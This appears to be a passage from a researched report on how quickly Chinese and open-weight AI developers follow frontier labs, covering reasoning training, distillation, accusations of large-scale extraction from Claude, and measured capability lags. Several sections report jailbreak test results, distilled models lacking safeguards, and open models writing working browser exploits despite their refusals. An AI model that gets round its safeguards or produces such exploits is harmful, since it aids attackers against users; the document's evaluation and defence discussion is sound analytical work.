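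A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write the answers with positive scores and less likely to write the others. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all score 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that can already solve some of the problems, and Erdil thought that building a good, cheap base model was most of the difficulty.

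The first model, R1-Zero, improved during training from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its answers grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps. But the answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. To make R1, the team started again from V3 with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 more examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and safe answers.

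The table compares DeepSeek's two models with o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results because OpenAI's API was hard to access from mainland China.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Codeforces, programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
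| Aider, editing software (%) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can easily check the answer, but trailed it on factual knowledge. Erdil counted 11 tests with scores for both models, and o1 scored higher on six. He expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish results that favor their own models.

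Guo and colleagues later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Erdil had estimated about $1 million and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but he had to use settings from an older DeepSeek paper. He assumed that the model wrote 65,536 answers in each training step, whereas the revised R1 paper gives 512, so the true number of operations was probably also much lower than his estimate.

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for o1. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho compares an estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 with a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10^25 for o1. He assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training added little. Because the two models score similarly, researchers have also used R1 to estimate the compute for o1's reasoning training, as in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. Such estimates can't show which company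 was more efficient at reasoning training.

If the factor of ten is roughly right, DeepSeek caught up in four months with a tenth of the compute. By the estimates discussed earlier, algorithmic progress alone would have taken between 8 and 25 months to reduce the compute needed that much. Something else must also have helped DeepSeek, although the real gap was probably longer than four months, since OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before showing it to the public.

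### Why following is easier than leading

A company that tries an untested method may spend a year on something that never works. After September 2024, every competitor knew that reasoning training worked. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did.

Leading labs also give hints, even when they keep the details secret. OpenAI announced that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, and that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to think. Rivals could see from this where to use their compute. DeepSeek already had a suitable training method, which scores answers in groups and which it had published early in 2024.

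Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The founder of Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, had worked at Google and Meta. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the French company Mistral in 2023, and two of them had helped build LLaMA.

Finally, followers can skip some of the leader's failed experiments. AI companies use most of the compute they buy for experiments, not for training the models they release. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper also helped other labs skip failed experiments by listing two approaches that had not worked. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* makes the same point about V3, which DeepSeek built after the field had advanced far beyond the original GPT-4.

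Economists call these effects knowledge spillovers, and they are not limited to language models. DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, its protein-folding system, at a competition in late 2020 but at first revealed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had used that outline to build RoseTTAFold, with about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 by Ho's estimate. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on the competition's proteins, against 90 for AlphaFold 2.

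Several companies reproduced o1's reasoning within months, some with several times less compute. Ho heard second-hand that Anthropic had done so about two weeks after the announcement. If true, this counts against the lead claim, because even a major discovery gave OpenAI only a short lead over its nearest rival.

### Can a follower make up for ten times less compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Ho asked whether companies in that position could make up the difference by using their compute better. They would need gains that help them much more than they help the leaders, since shared improvements leave the gap unchanged.

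DeepSeek might keep up by inventing faster than the leaders. It devised its own compressed attention, and a shortage of chips gives a company reason to try risky ideas that might save compute. But richer companies can test more ideas, and some methods, such as the transformer, save more compute at larger scale. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Ho found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after allowing for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also produced scaling laws, reasoning models and the modern transformer-based language model. Ho thought the richer companies would probably invent faster.

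Replication is more promising, but American companies can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can read theirs. A follower that learned the leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research.

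The last option is to train on the answers of the leaders' models. Ho thought this was the most useful of the three and guessed it could make a follower's compute go several times further. He doubted it would close the full tenfold gap, partly because a developer still has to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning to get strong reasoning in many fields.

Ho concluded that companies with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though he admitted that his evidence was limited and that a breakthrough could change the answer. The breakthrough underlying R1 was OpenAI's, so R1 is a weaker counterexample than it looks. OpenAI had also moved on to o1's successor, o3, by the time R1 came out. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1 and released it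 four months after o1.

His argument supports the entry claim well but the persistence claim much less, since a company that never leads can still follow within months.

### The followers in 2026

DeepSeek was the first of the new followers to be delayed. It had planned to release a successor, R2, in May 2025, and the Chinese authorities urged it to use chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* cites a Financial Times report that DeepSeek never completed a successful training run on those chips and went back to Nvidia's. Meanwhile, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 moved to the top of the open-model rankings. The persistence claim holds only if every capable follower is slow, and DeepSeek's delay did little to slow the others.

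Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open model in late November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scored 65, and the best models from OpenAI, Google and Meta fell in between. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.4 that month. DeepSeek has reached its V4 series and is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Alibaba keeps its larger Qwen 4 closed but still releases smaller models openly. One of these, with 27 billion weights, scored 20, the same as a small model from the American company Thinking Machines.

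These companies don't publish how much compute they have. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, while other Chinese developers combine Nvidia and domestic hardware. A chip shortage also limits how many customers a company can serve. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* gives this as one reason Chinese companies publish their weights, since foreign hosts with Nvidia chips can then run the models for them. If so, a chip shortage can make a strong model harder to train and also give its developer a reason to publish the weights.

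On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported delays at two of the followers, Zhipu and Moonshot, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter (published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but one source thought it might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power, in which case its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027. The sources blamed new American limits on renting chips abroad and better defences against training on American models' answers.

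Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that the defences slow the post-training of intermediate releases, while the loss of rented chips mainly threatens the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. This fits Ho's view that a follower needs both its own compute and some help from the leader.

Zhipu is already behind schedule with GLM-5.5, but the length of the delay is still a forecast. Moonshot's longer interval between releases is also a forecast, and it assumes a complete cut-off that may not happen. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 without the new flagship by building on an existing model with 750 billion weights. If Moonshot's interval doubles, its best model will be up to six months older than before when its successor replaces it. That would lengthen the lag considerably, but Kimi K4 would still come out about a year after K3.

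## How distillation copies skills from a stronger model

American defences against distillation could delay Zhipu and Moonshot only if those companies were getting something useful from American models. Distillation began as a way for a company to shrink its own models, and the original method needs information that a rival usually can't get.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used a large model, now usually called the teacher, to train a smaller one, the student. An image classifier gives a probability to every possible label, including the wrong ones. For a photograph of a BMW, it may give a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". An ordinary training label contains only the right answer, but the student can also learn from the teacher's probabilities which mistakes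 are more reasonable.

A good teacher is often so confident that the small probabilities have almost no effect on training. Hinton and colleagues therefore softened them with a number called the temperature, T. A network computes a raw score z for each label and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = e^(z_i / T) ÷ Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose the scores are 10 for the BMW, 5 for the garbage truck and 0 for the carrot. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3, 0.67 and 0.005 percent. At a temperature of 5, they are 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 percent. The ranking is the same, but the student can now learn from all three.

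The student's loss has two parts:

L = α × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − α) × (−log s_c)

Here p_i is the teacher's softened probability for label i, q_i is the student's at the same temperature, and s_c is the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1. The first part penalises the student for differing from the teacher, and the second for getting the answer wrong. Raising the temperature weakens the first part's influence on the weights by a factor of about T², so multiplying that part by T² compensates. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the second part had a much smaller weight than the first.

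"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. In another trial, the small network's training examples included no 3s. After an adjustment to one setting, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. The large network's probabilities for other digits had apparently contained enough information for the small one to learn what a 3 looks like.

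### What a paying customer receives

A language model computes probabilities of this kind at every step, for each of perhaps 100,000 or more possible tokens. To match them all, a developer needs the teacher's weights or the provider's help. A customer of a closed model mostly receives finished text, which contains one chosen token per step. The loss then shrinks to

L = −Σ_t log s(y_t)

where y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer and s(y_t) is the probability the student gave it. The student learns that the teacher wrote "therefore" at some point, but not that "so" was almost as likely. A rival can recover some of this by asking the same question many times, at a price. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for this practice, as he explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese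 LLMs?*

The Alpaca group trained its model this way in 2023, and the Berkeley test found that such imitations mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. Reasoning models gave imitators more to learn from because they write out their working. A student model learns little from seeing that the answer to a mathematics problem is "204", but several pages of working also show the method, including the checks and abandoned attempts. This gives companies a strong reason to hide their models' full reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1.

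A follower can also use a stronger model to grade the student's attempts or write new practice problems. Both help with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own answers, so "copying" describes these uses less accurately.

### What R1 passed on to smaller models

DeepSeek's release of R1 gave unusually clear evidence of what distillation transfers. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on 800,000 samples that R1 wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as ordinary fine-tuning on text, although Epoch AI says the smaller models learned from R1's full probabilities. Because the training used only text, the results are a fair guide to what a customer could achieve by training on a closed model's answers, provided the customer could see the reasoning.

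The table gives the percentage of correct answers in DeepSeek's own tests. For R1, the second column counts only the weights used for each token.

| Model | Weights in use | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
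| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o, not distilled from R1 | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not distilled from R1 | undisclosed | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 |

The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics competition. On GPQA, which also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, it scored far below GPT-4o, and even the largest Qwen student trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A student that DeepSeek built from a Llama model with 70 billion weights only matched Claude, at 65.2 percent. This fits the Berkeley finding that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training.

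The students also needed little text. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimates that the 800,000 samples contain about 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 3,700 times as many.

DeepSeek then tested whether a small model could reach the same level without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0 percent on AIME and 55.0 percent on GPQA, while the distilled model scored 72.6 and 62.1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists a similar case with a 7-billion-parameter model. Starting from the same base model, another group's reinforcement learning reached 36.7 percent on AIME, and distillation reached 55.5. For a follower with a modest budget, distilling a stronger model was clearly more effective than a long reinforcement learning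 run.

### Where copying falls short

Small students lose the hardest skills first. From the largest Qwen student to the smallest, the score falls by about 10 points on MATH and by 44 on AIME, the harder test. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the teacher's broad range of abilities.

Small students also need more examples. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students, trained on 800,000 examples, with Qwen models fine-tuned on s1K, a set of only about 1,000 carefully chosen solutions. At 32 billion weights, the model trained on s1K did about as well as DeepSeek's student on GPQA (60 percent for both) and nearly as well on MATH (87 percent against 91), but it scored only 37 percent on AIME, against 83. At 1.5 billion weights, it was far behind on all three tests, with 43 percent on MATH against 82.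 These comparisons are imperfect. The smallest models did not start from quite the same version of Qwen, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one answer changes a score by about three points. DeepSeek itself reported 73 percent on AIME for its 32-billion-weight student. Still, most of the large gaps are too big for these problems to explain.

Judging distillation by a few benchmarks can also make it look better than it is. Ho estimated that the R1 students needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models with the same GPQA scores, and at least a hundred times less than ordinary models with the same MATH scores. Because the estimates differed so much, he distrusted them and looked for models that had kept a wide range of abilities.

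One of Ho's examples was Olmo 3, an open American model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers had made other improvements too, so Ho treats sixfold as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. He also considered OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although the mini models often do worse at recalling facts. From these examples, he estimates that the gain across a broad set of skills is several-fold, not tenfold. The estimate is rough because distillation saved training text in one example and weights in the other.

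Even a several-fold saving shortens the wait considerably. In the earlier example, a lab with a tenth of the leader's budget had to wait until the cost of training had fallen tenfold, which took about 19 months. If distillation makes its compute go four times as far, the cost has to fall only 2.5-fold:

log 2.5 / log 4.2 ≈ 0.64 years, or about 8 months

Someone still has to build the teacher model first. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew the same conclusion as Amodei, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

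That limit applies to imitation alone, and a follower can keep training after it has learned what the teacher offers. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that further reinforcement learning by other groups raised the R1 students' scores on AIME. The 1.5-billion-parameter student went from 28.9 to 43.1 percent, a 7-billion one from 55.5 to 69.8, and the 32-billion one from 72.6 to 79.7, almost exactly R1's own score. The entry claim therefore depends less on any ceiling in distillation than on whether followers can carry out this second stage. Ho thought they could not avoid this reinforcement learning, which requires chips and practice tasks of their own.

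### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts, which Anthropic calls fraudulent because it does not sell access to Claude in China. It later accused Alibaba too, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

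| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning and software engineering over long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | programming, data analysis, operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies on topics that are politically sensitive in China |

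Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, a follower can begin learning from a frontier model within a day of its release.

The alleged distillation would explain much more about some companies than others. Ho assumed about 10,000 tokens per exchange and at least 10 million exchanges, which would have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the same number of tokens per exchange, DeepSeek would have got only about 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, although it may have used other companies' models as well.

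Outsiders cannot check these numbers. Anthropic says it traced the accounts with high confidence, but it has not published all the technical records it used. It competes with the companies it accused and has long supported limits on chip exports to China. SCSP presents the counts as Anthropic's allegations.

The American government went further on 8 September, when the NSA (electronic intelligence), CISA (cyber defence) and FBI (federal criminal investigation) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies accused those four companies, as well as StepFun and Zhipu, of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on a significant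 amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of data from American models.

The agencies list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but all three came out after DeepSeek had first released both. DeepSeek updated V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. In that case, those three models cannot explain the abilities of the versions that alarmed investors in January 2025.

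DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data to V3's pre-training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer that trains on the public web now does some accidental distillation, and no provider can stop that by closing accounts.

In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and built 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and improve training material in languages other than Chinese. The government documents encourage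 distillation as a way to get cheap AI into factories, but they contain no instruction for companies to copy American models.

Reuters found good evidence that the practice is common and that researchers discuss it openly. The papers it describes involve much smaller amounts of text than Anthropic alleges, so they provide little evidence of how the flagship models were made.

### The reply, and doubts about how much copying explains

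China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' accusations baseless the next day. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), describes distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. The ministry accused Washington of double standards, since American companies also distil Chinese models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

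The ministry is right that American companies do this. Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, as Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out. But Moonshot publishes its weights and allows such use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models without permission. The ministry replies that broad restrictions on where customers may live are themselves unfair. In talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment.

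The more important disagreement for the persistence claim is about why Chinese models have narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one reason, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Beren Millidge agrees with them in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026). He thinks text from frontier models is a very good way to start a model reasoning, especially if developers add it before the end of pre-training. But he calls it "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs" and doubts that losing it would greatly hamper them.

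SCSP wants the United States to stop the copying, but it also warns that a shrinking gap does not show why it shrank. In its chart of Epoch AI's capability index, the Chinese frontier was about 26 points behind the American one in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025, and about 9 points behind in November 2025. If distillation were the main cause, the gap would probably have kept closing in 2025, when the agencies say the campaigns were under way. However, the chart's values are approximate, and American companies were also spending more on compute.

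Distillation weakens the control claim because a competitor can copy a closed model's skills without copying its safeguards. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. This is plausible, since a developer that collects answers about programming collects few refusals. DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past a model's refusals. Without its external filter, R1 gave unsafe answers 86 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 12 percent for o1. These results show that a follower can match a leader's reasoning without matching its safeguards, though they do not show that distillation caused R1's weakness.

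### Defences and their effect

In February, Anthropic said it had built software to detect mass extraction, tightened its checks on the types of account copiers exploited most, and begun sharing technical warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training rival models without making them worse for ordinary customers.

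In September the agencies urged all American developers to take similar steps, including subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. This would make the copied data less useful without alerting the copier, but customers wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without knowing it.

The most direct evidence that defences work is the delays Reuters reported at Zhipu and Moonshot in November. Its sources also blamed the new limits on rented chips, so outsiders can't separate the two effects. Kyle Chan thinks the defences mainly slow intermediate releases, which would make those releases a better test than flagship models. Zhipu still published one, GLM-5.4, that month, but that is only one model, and Zhipu may have collected its training data earlier.

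A developer could better protect its best model's skills by selling the model only to selected customers, but it would lose much of its income. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, an opinion piece, predicts that even a complete loss of access would be a "temporary setback" for some companies. It predicts that independent laboratories would suffer most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data.

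Followers can also switch to open-weight teachers. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert observes that the best of these models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT, and suggests that they may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. Anyone with the weights can also compute the full probabilities that Hinton and colleagues used, which customers of closed models do not normally see. Open teachers will usually be somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, so a follower that lost access to American models would probably fall further behind, but it would not have to start over.

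## How far open and Chinese models lag the frontier

On 16 June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, probably the strongest open-weight model at the time. It was two to seven months behind the closed frontier, depending on the test.

AISI measured GLM-5.2's lag in hacking skills by comparing its release date with that of the closed model it matched, starting with 70 short tasks. The easiest suit someone with a technical job but little security knowledge, and the hardest normally need ten or more years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February:

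16 June 2026 − 5 February 2026 = 131 days, or about 4.3 months

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, gives the same figure.

AISI also let models attack simulated company networks on their own. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, ending up about where Claude Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, so the lag was almost seven months. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't carry out a long plan.

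DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, did worse on the networks. On the short tasks it matched Opus 4.5, which put it about five months behind. On The Last Ones it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. V4 Pro must therefore have lagged by more than seven months on that test, and AISI's summary figure of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

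AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts the model level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, but only level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall. A Mozilla report gives the shortest lag. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

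| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |

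The Terminal-Bench lag may be too short, since another closed model may have reached that score before Opus 4.7.

### General ability

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by 3.5 months on average since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. An open model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

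In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open models behind the best closed ones since January at four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch found the best open model available and the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six.

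Epoch's method also starts counting from a different point than AISI's, so the same releases can produce different lags. Suppose closed model A comes out on 1 January and a better one, B, on 1 May. An open model equal to A appears on 1 June, and the next open model comes out in October. AISI's method measures from A's release to the open model's, which gives a lag of five months. Epoch counts from the day B overtook A, so the lag is one month on 1 June and grows to five months by the end of September, with an average of about three.

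Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It dropped because American companies had released better models.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The average is twice the 3.5-month lag for open models in general, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. One reason is that the open group includes Meta's Llama models, which were ahead of the Chinese ones in some periods. Another is that Epoch used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as equal only if their scores were within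 one point. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, gives a more recent estimate of six and a half months.

### Tests that developers have not seen

CAISI estimates ability by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. It gave V4 Pro 800 points, Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1,260, each with a margin of about 28 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

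By this measure V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5, and so about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own report put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Both sets of results can be accurate, because DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. On one of these, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 63. On the other, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

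CAISI's later results for GLM-5.2 show a similar pattern. The table gives percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-style competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing known software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, unpublished | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench, attacking a browser component | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

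The top two rows show almost no gap, but those tests are now too easy to separate strong models. Training on benchmark-like problems could also explain the small gap. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do more of this, because their models tend to do worse on private tests. But GLM-5.2 also trails badly on ExploitBench, which is public, so difficulty probably explains part of the pattern.

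Zhipu claimed that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In a joint British and American test of its hacking skills, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

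The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 76 percent for the leading American models. K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious result, in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, but CAISI's earlier scores allow a rough minimum. In CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both from April, scored 41 and 57 percent on ExploitBench. K3 was still below both in July, so it was at least about three months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one round of testing and 24 in the other, so the two rounds are not perfectly comparable, but that difference is much smaller than the gap to GPT-5.5.

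Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, appeared in August. The company said it beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a major cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), so any gains came from further training. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on an Epoch cybersecurity index, but six to seven months behind closed models. The index is stronger evidence than the single benchmark Zhipu chose for its announcement, because it combines several.

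A model six months behind the frontier can still do damage. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

The Chinese models' safeguards would have done little to prevent this. GLM-5.2 refused most questions that openly stated a criminal purpose but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. Kimi K3 also attempted such work despite its safeguards.

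### What the figures leave out

The lag is probably longer than the published estimate when unreleased models are included. Epoch AI can rate only models with enough public test results, and the leading American companies sometimes withhold their strongest models for safety or commercial reasons.

Other choices instead make the measured lag longer. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Both institutes also switched off the American developers' external safeguards to measure the closed models' maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers get these models with the safeguards on. For a criminal, GLM-5.2 may therefore be closer to the best available tool than its lag implies.

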